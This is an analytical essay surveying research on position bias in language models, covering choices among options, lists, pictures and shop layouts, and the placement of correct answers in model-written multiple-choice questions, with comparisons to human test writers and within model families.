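A preference for a position can decide close choices and leave clear ones untouched, even if its strength never changes. Suppose a model compares options X and Y. Let δ be its preference for X over Y on content, measured in log-odds as above, and let α be the advantage it gives to whichever option comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then

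- α + δ when X is first
- α − δ when Y is first

The model picks the same position in both orders only if α + δ and α − δ have the same sign, which happens when δ is smaller than α in absolute value. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the two numbers are 1.5 and 0.5, so the model picks the first option in both orders. With α = 1 and δ = 3, they are 4 and −2, so it picks X in both orders.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* provides the most direct test. Seven open models chose between two investments, each described by its expected return and risk, and saw every pair in both orders. In some pairs, one investment had a higher return and lower risk. In others, the higher return came with higher risk. In a third group, the two investments had equal value under the study's formula for weighing return against risk. The table shows how often the models picked the same position in both orders.

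| Type of pair | Decided by position | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| One option clearly better | 0% | 0% |
| Higher return, higher risk | 14% | 4% to 20% |
| Equal value | 42% | 27% to 59% |

The main text of the paper limits the bias to identical investments, but figures in its appendix contradict that. About one in seven ordinary trade-offs also depended on the order of the options, although none of the 1,260 clear comparisons did.

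The advantage of a position is closer to constant in some of these models than in others. When the researchers sorted the pairs by difficulty, the average advantage varied by only 0.07 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with an overall advantage of nearly 0.6. For Gemma 2 9B it varied by 0.90, more than the overall advantage of about 0.8. So for some models the size of the advantage depends on the pair, in addition to its effect being easier to notice when the options are close.

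Five of the seven models favoured the first option in both samples of pairs, but Gemma 4 31B favoured the second. Qwen3 8B favoured the first option in one sample, with an advantage of 0.30, and the second in the other, with an advantage of 0.99.

Choices between tools that do the same job should also be near-ties. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to choose among online services for tasks such as weather forecasts and translation. They built ten groups of five interchangeable services, wrote 100 requests for each group, and rotated the list so that every service came first once per request. Position bias, measured as half the total deviation from an even spread, ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with a possible maximum of 0.8 for five positions. The score doesn't show which positions the models favoured, but the researchers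 report a preference for services listed earlier.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that position bias was usually high where a model had no favourite service and low where it had one. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that picks the same service in all five rotations must pick every position once, which makes its position bias zero. A model without a favourite could have chosen at random, which would have kept both its service bias and its position bias low, but these models often chose by position instead. For Qwen3 235B, position bias did not rise steadily as the list grew from two to five services, and it depended more on which services were listed.

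The third test made the same questions progressively harder to answer. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino gave five models 7,609 Italian questions, each with two possible answers. The models answered first with a passage containing the correct answer, and then without the passage. In a third version, both answers were irrelevant to the question, and the researchers treated one of them as correct. They also used two sets of paired English texts, in which people had judged one text in each pair better than the other. The pairs in WebGPT are answers to open questions, and those in Winning Arguments are replies from an online debating forum.

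The table shows, in percentage points, each model's accuracy when the correct or better option came first minus its accuracy when that option came second. Positive numbers mean the model favoured the first option.

| Model | With passage | Without passage | Both irrelevant | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
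| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |

For every model, the gap was larger without the passage and largest when both answers were irrelevant. Labruna and colleagues call this growth exponential, but three levels of difficulty are too few to show that. Replies that named neither option contributed to some of the gaps. Without the passage, 27% of Llama's replies were unusable when the correct answer was second, compared with 7% when it was first. These replies seem to be counted as wrong, so Llama's 37-point gap overstates its preference for the first option.

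The signs in the table vary too much to support a general claim about primacy. With the passage, all five models slightly favoured the first option. When both answers were irrelevant, three favoured the first and two the second, and Phi-4 had changed direction twice by that point. On Winning Arguments, all five strongly favoured the second option, including the four that favoured the first on WebGPT. Uncertainty increased the effect of order but didn't determine which position was favoured.

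Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from online debates, where a stronger argument often follows and answers a weaker one. That would explain why the reversal is so consistent on forum replies, but the two English sets differ in several ways. The models saw the question when judging which WebGPT answer was more useful, but they judged which forum reply was more persuasive without seeing the post that both replies answered. Asking the models which of two WebGPT answers is more persuasive would show whether the instruction alone can shift their preference from the first option to the second.

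## The preference for the central options

With four options, many models choose B and C more often than A and D, which looks like center bias. At least three biases can cause or add to this pattern. A model may be biased toward the letters B and C, toward the middle of a list of any length, or against the last option. The table shows which positions each bias favours as the list gets longer.

| Habit | Three options | Four options | Five options | Ten options |
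|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the letters B and C | Second and last | Second and third | Second and third | Second and third |
| Likes the middle | Second | Second and third | Third | Fifth and sixth |
| Avoids the last option | First two | First three | First four | First nine |

If a model avoids the last option, its score can falsely suggest center bias, even though the first option gains as much as the middle ones. For example, if a model choosing among four options picks each of the first three 30% of the time and the last 10%, the two middle options receive 60% of its choices and the two end options 40%. With ten options, the same pattern would be hard to see, since the other nine could rise only from 10% to 11.1% each.

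Adding a fifth option can separate the effect of the letter D from the effect of being last, because D is then fourth. B and C are still second and third, so separating their effects from those of their positions requires shuffling or removing the labels.

### Exam questions with more and fewer options

Wei and colleagues counted how often six models chose each letter on benchmarks with two, four and five options. On the four-option tests, most models chose B or C more often than those letters were correct. On ARC, for instance, Llama 2 13B chose A 1.4% of the time, B 42.0%, C 43.4% and D 13.1%, while each letter was correct between 22.6% and 26.5% of the time.

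Their five-option test, a set of mathematical word problems called MathQA, tells more about the habits behind such numbers.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.8% | 20.3% | 22.6% | 20.9% | 15.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.7% | 18.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 16.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 1.2% | 20.7% | 30.6% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 22.9% | 45.7% | 25.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.2% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
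| Llama 2 13B | 0.3% | 57.3% | 37.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 7.1% | 4.1% |

GPT-3.5 comes closest to a preference for the middle. On questions with five options, it chose C about twice as often as C was correct, B and D slightly more often than they were correct, and A and E far less often. On the four-option MMLU, it chose D 20.6% of the time, although D was correct 26.9% of the time. Since it no longer underchose D when E was added, the model seems to have avoided the last position rather than the letter D.

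Llama 2 13B seems to favour the letters B and C rather than the central positions. It rarely chose D, although D is as close to the middle of five options as B is. On Winogrande, which has two options, it chose B 99.5% of the time, and swapping the letters in the same study showed that this choice followed the letter. Llama 2 70B is harder to classify, because a preference for C among five options could be for the letter or for the middle position.

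PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro show a pattern that the three explanations don't cover. They almost never chose A, but they chose E at least as often as it was correct. Gemini Pro showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where it chose A 13.7% of the time (A was correct 23.0% of the time) and D, the last option, 30.6% of the time (D was correct 26.9% of the time). Avoiding the first option shifts answers to the others, which makes B and C look popular too.

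These models got only 14% to 31% of MathQA questions right, so their choices reflect a preference for certain positions more than knowledge. Three scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Some replies may have contained no usable answer, in which case the shares describe only the rest. The tests also differ in more than the number of options. Llama 2 7B chose A 57.4% of the time on ARC but 0.05% on HellaSwag, which also has four options and asks how a short description continues.

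Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, gave eight models multiple-choice prompts with no meaning, so that differences in content could not affect the choice. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two Llama 3 models favoured the first option whether there were four or five. Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last and third options when there were four, and the middle options when there were five. This could be a change from recency bias to center bias, or a constant preference for C and D, which are the last two of four options and the third and fourth of five.

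In this test, gpt-3.5-turbo favoured the first option when there were four, but leaned towards the end of the list when there were five. The preference for middle options that GPT-3.5 showed on MathQA therefore did not appear when the questions were empty.

In the teacher-exam test in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, some models avoided D, the last of the four options. The cause could be the letter itself, its position, or the three solved examples before each question, if D was rarely the answer in them. Adding a fifth option would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that avoids the last position should then do better when the correct answer is D and worse when it is E.

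### Three items from a longer list

An older experiment shows that a preference for the middle can disappear as the list grows. Eicher and Irgolič (2024), in *Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, asked gpt-3.5-turbo and claude-instant-1.2 to select three items from a list of 5, 10, 15, 20 or 26. The items were single letters or numbers in a bulleted list without option labels, and none was better than another. Each model repeated the task 1,000 times for every list length and setting.

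GPT-3.5-turbo often returned the first three items in their original order. A random selection would do so in 1.7% of lists of five and 0.0064% of lists of 26. In its other replies, the model still chose items from the start and end of longer lists more often than from the middle, which is the opposite of center bias.

In short lists, Claude-instant-1.2 avoided the first position and favoured the central ones. As the lists grew, it came to favour the third position and avoided the first two and the last. The third position is the middle of a five-item list, but the middle of a 26-item list falls at the thirteenth and fourteenth. A preference for the third position therefore fits the results for both short and long lists better than a preference for the middle, which fits only the short ones.

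The list had no option labels, so a preference for the label C can't explain this. But the model strongly favoured some of the letters it was choosing from over others, and in long lists it hardly ever picked certain letters. Eicher and Irgolič always asked for three items, so it is also unclear whether claude-instant-1.2 would favour the third place if asked for only one.

More recent tests with long lists don't show a peak in the middle either. Lin and colleagues gave models 160 candidates, and the models favoured the front of the list. In Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment, most models spread their choices almost evenly over 48 positions when the songs were in random order and had no recommendation counts. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini leaned modestly towards early songs, and human listeners favoured early songs much more strongly than most models did.

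### Choosing from a picture

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options in 100 text tasks and 100 picture tasks. Each model answered each task 50 times without written reasoning. Across the tasks about position, the researchers report preferences for the center, the right and the top.

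Their main example is a grid of nine cells with the top-left cell filled in black. They conclude that all the models share a preference for the center, but the individual results they describe are more mixed:

| Model | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Middle-right cell, 49 of 50 | Top-left cell, 35 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Mostly the bottom row | Center cell, 47 of 50 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Spread out, center cell most often | Top-left cell, 48 of 50 |

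The models preferred the center cell in only two of these six cases. In two others, they preferred the black cell, which is also the first in reading order.

Positions in a picture only partly correspond to positions in a list. In a column of drawers, the top drawer corresponds to the first option, so the preference for it could be ordinary primacy bias. A three-by-three grid has both rows and columns, and its center cell is both the middle of the picture and the fifth cell in reading order. The preference for right-pointing and up-pointing arrows concerns the arrows' direction rather than their position, since it persisted when the researchers rearranged them.

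The picture most like a four-option list showed a row of four roses, identical except that the third was very slightly blurred. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and language, the most frequent choice was the second or third rose. The exception was GPT-5.1 in Chinese, which favoured the fourth. Qwen 3.6 Plus in English chose the third rose 28 times and the second 22 times, and never chose either end. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as sensitivity to the blur, because most models preferred the blurred rose, but its central position could also explain that preference.

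Center bias would explain why both middle roses were popular, while the blur on the third rose would explain only that rose's popularity. The blur could still have an effect, especially on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the third rose 44 times in English and all 50 times in Chinese. Moving the blur to the first or last rose would show how much of the preference depends on it.

A text task in the same study had four labeled but empty options, and most models favored C. The researchers attribute this to the label, but C was also in third place. In one of the tasks that used Greek letters instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose gamma 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 72%. The researchers' explanation is that gamma is frequent in scientific texts. If the Greek letters were in their usual order, however, gamma was also third, so a preference for third place would produce the same result.

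### Products on a page and in a list

Shopping agents, models that choose and buy products for a user, allow a closer comparison between a page and a list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock shop with eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products 500 times in each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and fitness watches, and varied prices, ratings and badges at random. They then used a regression to estimate how much each row and column added to a product's chance of being chosen.

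All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in the columns. The estimates imply these shares for eight products that differ only in position:

| Model | First column | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has a clear center bias across the columns. This bias disappeared when the researchers gave it the same kind of product data as a plain text list. The estimates for the list imply that Claude would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time, the second and third 16% each, and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 favoured the first position in both formats. In the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third product most often, an estimated 22% of the time, but this estimate is based on only 100 shuffles per category.

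Allouah and colleagues rightly conclude that position effects don't depend on reading a picture of the page, but Claude's result shows that the pattern of those effects can. The layout may not be the only cause, because the reply formats also differed. With the page, the instructions asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. With the list, the model had to give the number of the chosen product first and a brief reason afterwards. Testing both reply formats with both layouts would separate the effect of the layout from that of the reply format.

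Claude's preference for the middle columns was hard to remove with instructions. Telling the model to ignore position left the column estimates almost unchanged. When the instructions also described the user as price-sensitive, the second column was still the most favored, but the first overtook the fourth and the differences between columns shrank. As in the near-ties between investments, position mattered less when the model had a clearer reason to choose.

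### One model with several preferences

Researchers have tested gpt-3.5-turbo in enough ways to show how much a description of its bias depends on the task.

| Task | Number of options | What the model favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing film summaries, in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* | 2 | The second, about 89% of the time in one run |
| MMLU, in the 2023 test by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues | 4 | C, 32% |
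| MMLU, in Wei and colleagues | 4 | B, 31% |
| Prompts without content, in Jeong and colleagues | 4 | The first |
| Mathematical word problems, in Wei and colleagues | 5 | C, 46% |
| Prompts without content, in Jeong and colleagues | 5 | The fourth or last |
| Picking three items, in Eicher and Irgolič | 5 to 26 | The first three |
| Classification, in Wang and colleagues | 42 to 77 | Early labels |

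The labels explain part of the variation. The preference for C in the 2023 exam test was mostly a label bias. The item lists had no labels and the classification lists had numbers, so in both, the model's tendency to choose early items could show without a competing preference for the letter C.

This doesn't explain why the model favoured the second film summary so strongly, or why its preference moved from the start to the end of an empty list when a fifth option was added. Some of the differences may arise because OpenAI released several versions of the model under the same name. Eicher and Irgolič used the June 2023 version, and Wei and colleagues used the November one. Updates can change a model's preference, as happened when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release and the model's preference in the mock shop switched from the bottom row to the top.

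gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore "primacy-biased" when it picks items from a list, but not when it answers lettered exam questions. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 is "center-biased" when it chooses among columns on a page, but not when it chooses from a list. Such labels are useful only when given with the model version, the task, the number of options, and how the options are labeled and arranged.

Calling a model "center-biased" also requires stronger evidence than calling it "primacy-biased", because the middle position, unlike the first, changes with the number of options. A model with a center bias should therefore shift its choices when that number changes, as GPT-3.5 seemed to do between exam questions with four options and those with five. In the plain lists of eight or more options, researchers mostly found preferences for the front. The exceptions, claude-instant-1.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash,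 favoured the third position.

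## Where models put the right answer when they write questions

When a model knows the answer to a question, it can pick the right option wherever it appears, which hides any position preference. When it writes a question, its knowledge doesn't determine where the right answer goes. For example, knowing that Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun gives it no reason to list Mercury first or third. Every question it writes, even an easy one, is therefore evidence about its position preference.

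Karch, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?*, wanted to estimate how much new information a collection of texts holds for a language model. They had GPT-4o write four-option questions about doctoral theses, Wikipedia articles and model-written chapters, ten per request. In all three sets, GPT-4o put the correct answer at B or C about 80% of the time. The researchers then rotated the correct answers through all four positions and had GPT-4o and a Llama model answer the questions. Both models still favoured some positions, but less than GPT-4o had when writing. This is weak evidence that the preference is smaller when answering, because both models got more than 97% right when they could read the source passage, which left few errors that could reveal a preference.

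### Ten models and three kinds of question

Tang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how models write questions. They gave two kinds of material to ten language models and a third kind to five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

- For school subjects, each model wrote 40 questions per request on five topics in each of mathematics, chemistry, biology, history and geography. That makes 200 questions per subject and 1,000 in all.
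- For reading comprehension, it wrote 16 questions on each of 30 BBC News articles, or 480 in all.
- For images, it wrote 16 questions on each of 30 pictures, again 480 in all. The researchers had Gemini models turn photographs from a public collection into abstract pictures, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

In the standard prompts, the researchers asked for four options with one correct answer, without specifying the correct answer's position. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, so that a model always chose its most probable next token.

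The table shows the positions each model favoured in the school subjects and the relative standard deviation of its position shares (at most 1.73) in two of the tasks.

| Model | Favoured | School subjects | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | A, slightly | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | A | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 4B | B | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | B | 0.70 | 0.94 |
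| Qwen3 30B Thinking | B | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | B | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | B | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | B and C | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | B and C | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The vision-language models were no more balanced. Their scores ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.97 for LLaVA, an open model built on Mistral 7B. The Llama vision-language model again favoured A. Chi-square tests rejected an even spread across answer positions for every model on every task.

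Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3 Pro distributed right answers very differently. On the school subjects, Llama put 47.9% of them at A and Gemini put 13.4% there. The other shares can be estimated from the published bias scores. Llama must have put roughly 17% at each of the other three positions, while Gemini must have put about 83% at B and C combined and only about 4% at D.

For some models in the middle of the table, "B" only roughly describes where they put the correct answer. In the news task, DeepSeek-Chat's correct answers had a summed deviation of 0.76. If only B had held more than an even share of them, the relative standard deviation would have been at least 0.88, but it was 0.77. Two positions must therefore have held more than an even share. The same calculation shows this for Qwen3 30B Thinking.

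Position D held too few correct answers for nearly every model and task, whichever position the model used most. The order of writing may contribute to this. A model writes its options from first to last, so the correct one lands in D only if the model hasn't already put it in A, B or C. To spread the answers evenly, the model would have to put the correct option in A for a quarter of the questions, in B for a third of those remaining, and in C for half of those still left. If it instead had a 50% chance of placing the correct option at each of those three steps, the shares for A to D would be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. This arithmetic doesn't explain why Gemini so often skips A and so rarely skips both B and C.

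### Subjects that pull in different directions

In mathematics, most of the models tended towards A, including some that preferred B elsewhere. Pooling the subjects can hide such differences, because a surplus at A in one subject offsets a shortage in another. The table gives the summed deviation, which is at most 1.5, for three of the models.

| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | History | Geography | All five |
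|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Qwen3 30B Thinking placed correct answers less evenly in each subject than across all five combined, so its pooled score understates how easily a student could guess the answers on a single-subject test. Gemini 3 Pro's five subject scores average 0.66, the same as its pooled score. This can happen only if it overused nearly the same positions in every subject, so it seems to have kept its center bias even in mathematics.

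Llama 3.2 3B spread correct answers almost evenly across positions in biology, but its scores in history imply that a single position, presumably A, held about 80% of them. Changing the subject under the same prompt can thus affect the bias as much as changing the model. Tang and colleagues describe mathematics as having relatively low bias. Its mean summed deviation across the ten models, 0.55, is lower than that of history and geography but slightly higher than that of chemistry (0.52) and biology (0.53).

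They don't explain the shift towards A in mathematics. The model may work out the result first, write it down, and then alter it to make the wrong options. Another possibility is that some of the answer keys are wrong. For example, a question by Llama 3.2 3B asks for the angle whose cosine is 0.5 and offers 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°. The model named A as correct, although the right answer is 60°, option C. This question is counted under A because the count uses the answer the model names. In such cases the model is partly answering its own question, so a habit of answering A would look like a habit of placing the correct option first.

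The design also limits the strength of this evidence. Each model's 1,000 school questions come from only 25 lists, each written in a single response, so when a model writes its thirtieth question, the previous 29 answers are in its context. If it happens to start with a run of As, it may continue the pattern. The 200 history questions by Llama 3.2 3B come from five such lists, so the chi-square of 329, which assumes 200 independent questions, overstates the evidence. This matters less for the overall shapes, because they rest on more lists.

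A temperature of 0 may also exaggerate the preferences, because a model that gives one position a slightly higher probability can then choose it for every question. Tang and colleagues used one standard prompt per task and acknowledge that other prompts or sampling settings may produce different preferences.

### Asking for an even spread

To reduce this bias, Tang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts asking for the positions of the correct answers to be approximately balanced across the questions in the request. The positions generally became more even in all three tasks. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to perfect balance in the sets of 16 questions, and Qwen3 30B Thinking also improved a great deal, but the smaller models still had trouble.

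A similar instruction failed when each question came from a separate request. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked each of six models for 1,000 medical questions at a temperature of 1. The prompt said that the correct answer should be evenly distributed among A, B, C and D. All six models deviated significantly from an even spread. GPT-4o put 46.8% of its correct answers at B and 5.5% at D. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, put 54.6% at C and 4.5% at A.

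The two instructions require different abilities. Within one list, a model can balance the answers without randomness, just by keeping count of the positions it has used. If five of the first 12 correct answers are at A, four at B, two at C and one at D, the next few should go mostly to D and C. The model could also repeat the order A, B, C, D, or decide on the whole answer key before it writes the first question.

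In separate requests there is no count to track, because no request contains the results of the others. A single question can't be evenly distributed, so the model can follow the instruction only by choosing a position at random. Over many requests,

share of position i ≈ average probability that the model puts the answer at i

and the shares come out even only if those probabilities average 25% for each position. The model can't make up for a surplus at B later, because it has no way of knowing that there is one. Sampling at a higher temperature adds variety, but it doesn't guarantee that the four probabilities become equal.

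Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used different models, prompts and temperatures, so their results alone don't prove that the list makes the difference. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence, because they asked the same models for random numbers both in one list and in separate requests. In one test, the models had to imitate a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time. GPT-4o matched this rate almost exactly when it wrote 1,000 results in one list. In 1,000 separate requests, it missed by 31 percentage points, about as much as a model would if it always gave the likelier result.

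Lists were still unreliable. Across 15 kinds of random numbers, many of them harder to produce than coin flips, GPT-4o did best with lists but passed the statistical test for only six. The median model passed one. With a separate request for each number, ten of the 11 models passed none. The two models tested at different list lengths also drifted away from the target once a list grew beyond about 1,000 numbers.

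Some of the models in the study by Tang and colleagues may have done so well because they had only four answer positions and 16 questions, which is a much easier case. An experiment is still needed that gives one model the same balancing instruction and the same topics, once in a list and once in separate requests. Someone who only needs a usable test can have a program shuffle the options after the model has written them.

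### Human test writers

People who write test questions also favour the middle. In *Guess where* (2003), the psychologists Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel report that writers of isolated questions prefer middle positions to the ends by up to three or four to one. At that ratio, 75% to 80% of the correct answers to four-option questions would be at B and C. GPT-4o's 80% in the questions for Karch and colleagues is about equal to the strongest human preference, and Gemini 3 Pro's 83% is slightly higher.

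When answering single questions, test-takers prefer the middle positions about as strongly as test writers do, and in a typical four-option test about 55% of their wrong answers are at the two central positions. This preference makes questions with a correct answer in the middle easier and worse at separating strong students from weak ones. A model that puts most correct answers at B and C may therefore make its test easier.

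Professional test makers move the answers around, so their finished answer keys are much more even. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) describes the formerly secret rules of Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation. In a section of 25 four-option questions, each position had to hold between four and nine correct answers, no position could be correct more than three times in a row, and none could go unused for about half the section. Informal guidelines also required some short runs. Only about 17% of randomly generated keys meet both the rules and this requirement. Ten published SATs, the American college entrance test, showed traces of a similar policy. Among five-option questions, the correct answer was in the same position as in the previous question 16% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

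A balanced key helps people who guess. They can answer the questions they know, count how often they used each position, and choose the least-used position for the rest. In a simulation on the ten SATs, test-takers who knew 90% of the answers guessed 33% of the other questions correctly, compared with about 21% by chance. Across all levels of knowledge, the strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score. Bar-Hillel and Attali therefore recommend placing the answers at random, and the Israeli institute switched to random placement in 1999.

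A model that balances its answers within a list would have the same weakness. If each set of 16 questions has exactly four correct answers at each position, a student who knows 15 of the answers can work out the position of the last without reading the question. The near-zero bias in Tang and colleagues' balanced sets is a good result for the average spread, but it doesn't make each answer's position unpredictable, whereas shuffling each question's options independently does.

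People tend to choose the middle, but the reason is less clear. Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, compares writing a multiple-choice question to playing hide-and-seek. The first and last places stand out, so they feel like poor hiding places and writers avoid them. But when diners chose from restaurant menus, where nothing is hidden, dishes at the beginning and end had a small advantage. Bar-Hillel concludes that the purpose of the choice matters as well as the layout of the list.

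Models could have picked up the human habit without any such reason. Karch and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training data contained questions with a similar distribution. That is plausible if the questions came from raw question banks, which usually have too many correct answers in the middle positions, but less so if they came from published professional tests, which spread correct answers almost evenly. It also wouldn't explain the Llama models' behavior, since human writers avoid both the first and last positions, while Llama 3.1 8B put nearly half of its correct answers first.

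## Whether models of one family share a preference

Both Llama models in the study by Tang and colleagues put nearly half of their correct answers first, and no other model came close. Two models are too few to establish a family preference, though the result suggests one. Models in a family share a preference if they resemble each other more than they resemble models from other families. If nearly every model favoured B, agreement on B within a family would not be evidence of a family preference.

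To share a preference, models of one family must favour the same positions. Similar bias scores don't establish this, because a model with primacy bias and a sibling with recency bias can have the same score. Two models that both favour the first option meet this condition even if one has only a mild bias.

### The evidence from written questions

Tang and colleagues report similar patterns within families. The table groups nine of their ten models by family and shows how often each put the correct answer first when writing questions on school subjects.

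| Family | With labels (at A) | Family average | Without labels (first place) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (3.1 8B, 3.2 3B) | 47.9%, 47.1% | 47.5% | 56.8%, 57.9% |
| Qwen3 (4B, 30B Instruct, 30B Thinking) | 31.7%, 19.9%, 29.3% | 27.0% | 40.8%, 42.3%, 42.2% |
| DeepSeek (Reasoner, Chat) | 28.5%, 17.0% | 22.8% | 55.2%, 22.9% |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash, 3 Pro) | 11.2%, 13.4% | 12.3% | 10.8%, 23.9% |

The tenth model, Mistral 7B, has no sibling in the study.

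A variance split expresses the clustering as one number. Tang and colleagues don't calculate it, so the figures that follow are a new calculation from their published shares. Let aⱼ be the share at A for model j, m the average over all nine models, m_f the average of family f, and n_f the number of models in that family. The part of the variance that family accounts for is

Σ n_f (m_f − m)² ÷ Σ (aⱼ − m)²

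This ratio is 1 if models in the same family are identical and 0 if all families have the same average. For the shares with labels, it is 1,307.8 ÷ 1,454.5, or about 0.90.

Grouping nine models into four families would account for some of the variation among them even if family had no effect. If the models were assigned at random to families of these sizes, the grouping would account for (4 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1), or 37.5%, of the variation on average. There are 1,260 ways to divide nine models into one group of three and three groups of two. Only 13 of them, including the real one, reach 90%, so random assignment would do so about 1% of the time.

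Most of this comes from the two extreme families. Without the Llama models, family accounts for 64% of the variance, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 13 of the 105 possible groupings account for at least as much. With only Qwen3 and DeepSeek left, family accounts for 13%, less than the 25% expected by chance. Qwen3 30B Thinking, at 29.3%, is much closer to DeepSeek-Reasoner than to Qwen3 30B Instruct.

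The share of correct answers at A is also only part of a model's distribution across positions. Tang and colleagues' published bias scores imply that all five Qwen3 and DeepSeek models put roughly 40% to 53% of their correct answers at B. Models within each of these two families therefore share a preference for B, but the two families also share it with each other, so the four families show only three distinct patterns.

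Nine models is a small sample, and the families also differ in model size and release date. The Llama models are small and date from 2024, while the Gemini models are newer commercial systems. Small size alone can't explain Llama's preference, since Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B put only 31.7% and 33.1% of their correct answers at A. Mistral 7B's version also dates from 2024, which suggests that age isn't the whole explanation either, but one unrelated model of the same age isn't enough to rule it out.

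The figures also come from one standard prompt for the school questions, and changing the prompt can change how similar the models within a family are. When Tang and colleagues removed the labels, the three Qwen3 models ended up within 1.5 points of each other, but the two DeepSeek models moved 32 points apart. Family then accounted for 73% of the variance instead of 90%.

Even the close match between the two Llama models comes partly from pooling five subjects. The smaller model's summed deviation was about half the larger model's in chemistry (0.22 against 0.46) but nearly twice as large in history (1.11 against 0.64).

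### Siblings that disagree

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found the opposite on exam questions. They compared four sizes of the original LLaMA and three sizes of Llama 2, and found no consistent pattern in which letters the models favoured within either family. Models in each family had the same training data, so they should favour the same letters if some letters are more often correct in that data and models pick up their preference from it. The researchers suspect the bias comes from an interaction between the training data, the order in which the model sees it, the model's size and the training settings.

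Putting five solved examples before each question didn't reveal a family pattern either. The examples changed the models' preferences, and LLaMA 30B went from avoiding C to favouring it, but models within a family didn't change in the same way.

The same study found different preferences in two models of equal size, Falcon 40B and its instruction-tuned version. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to one position, the base model was most accurate at the third (64.8%) and the tuned version at the fourth (69.1%). Both did poorly when the answer was first or second.

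The Llama 2 models also differed from one another on Wei and colleagues' mathematical word problems, where the 7B model chose A most often, the 13B model B and the 70B model C.

Jeong and colleagues used empty prompts so that knowledge would not affect the comparison. They had two models from each of four families pick from randomly generated letters, about 1,000 times per model. The table shows which positions each model favoured, followed by a score for how evenly it used the four positions.

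| Model | Four options | Five options | Evenness with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First | Fourth or last | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o mini | First | First | 0.065 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Last and third | Fourth or last | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No position named | Middle | 0.004 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First | First | 0.004 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Last and third | Middle | 0.131 |
| Llama 3 8B | First | First | 0.027 |
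| Llama 3 70B | First | First | 0.089 |

The evenness score is what Jeong and colleagues call the lucky rate. If pᵢ is the share of choices at position i, it equals

4 ÷ Σ (1/pᵢ)

It is 0.25 for a model that uses all four positions equally and falls towards zero when a model almost never picks one of them.

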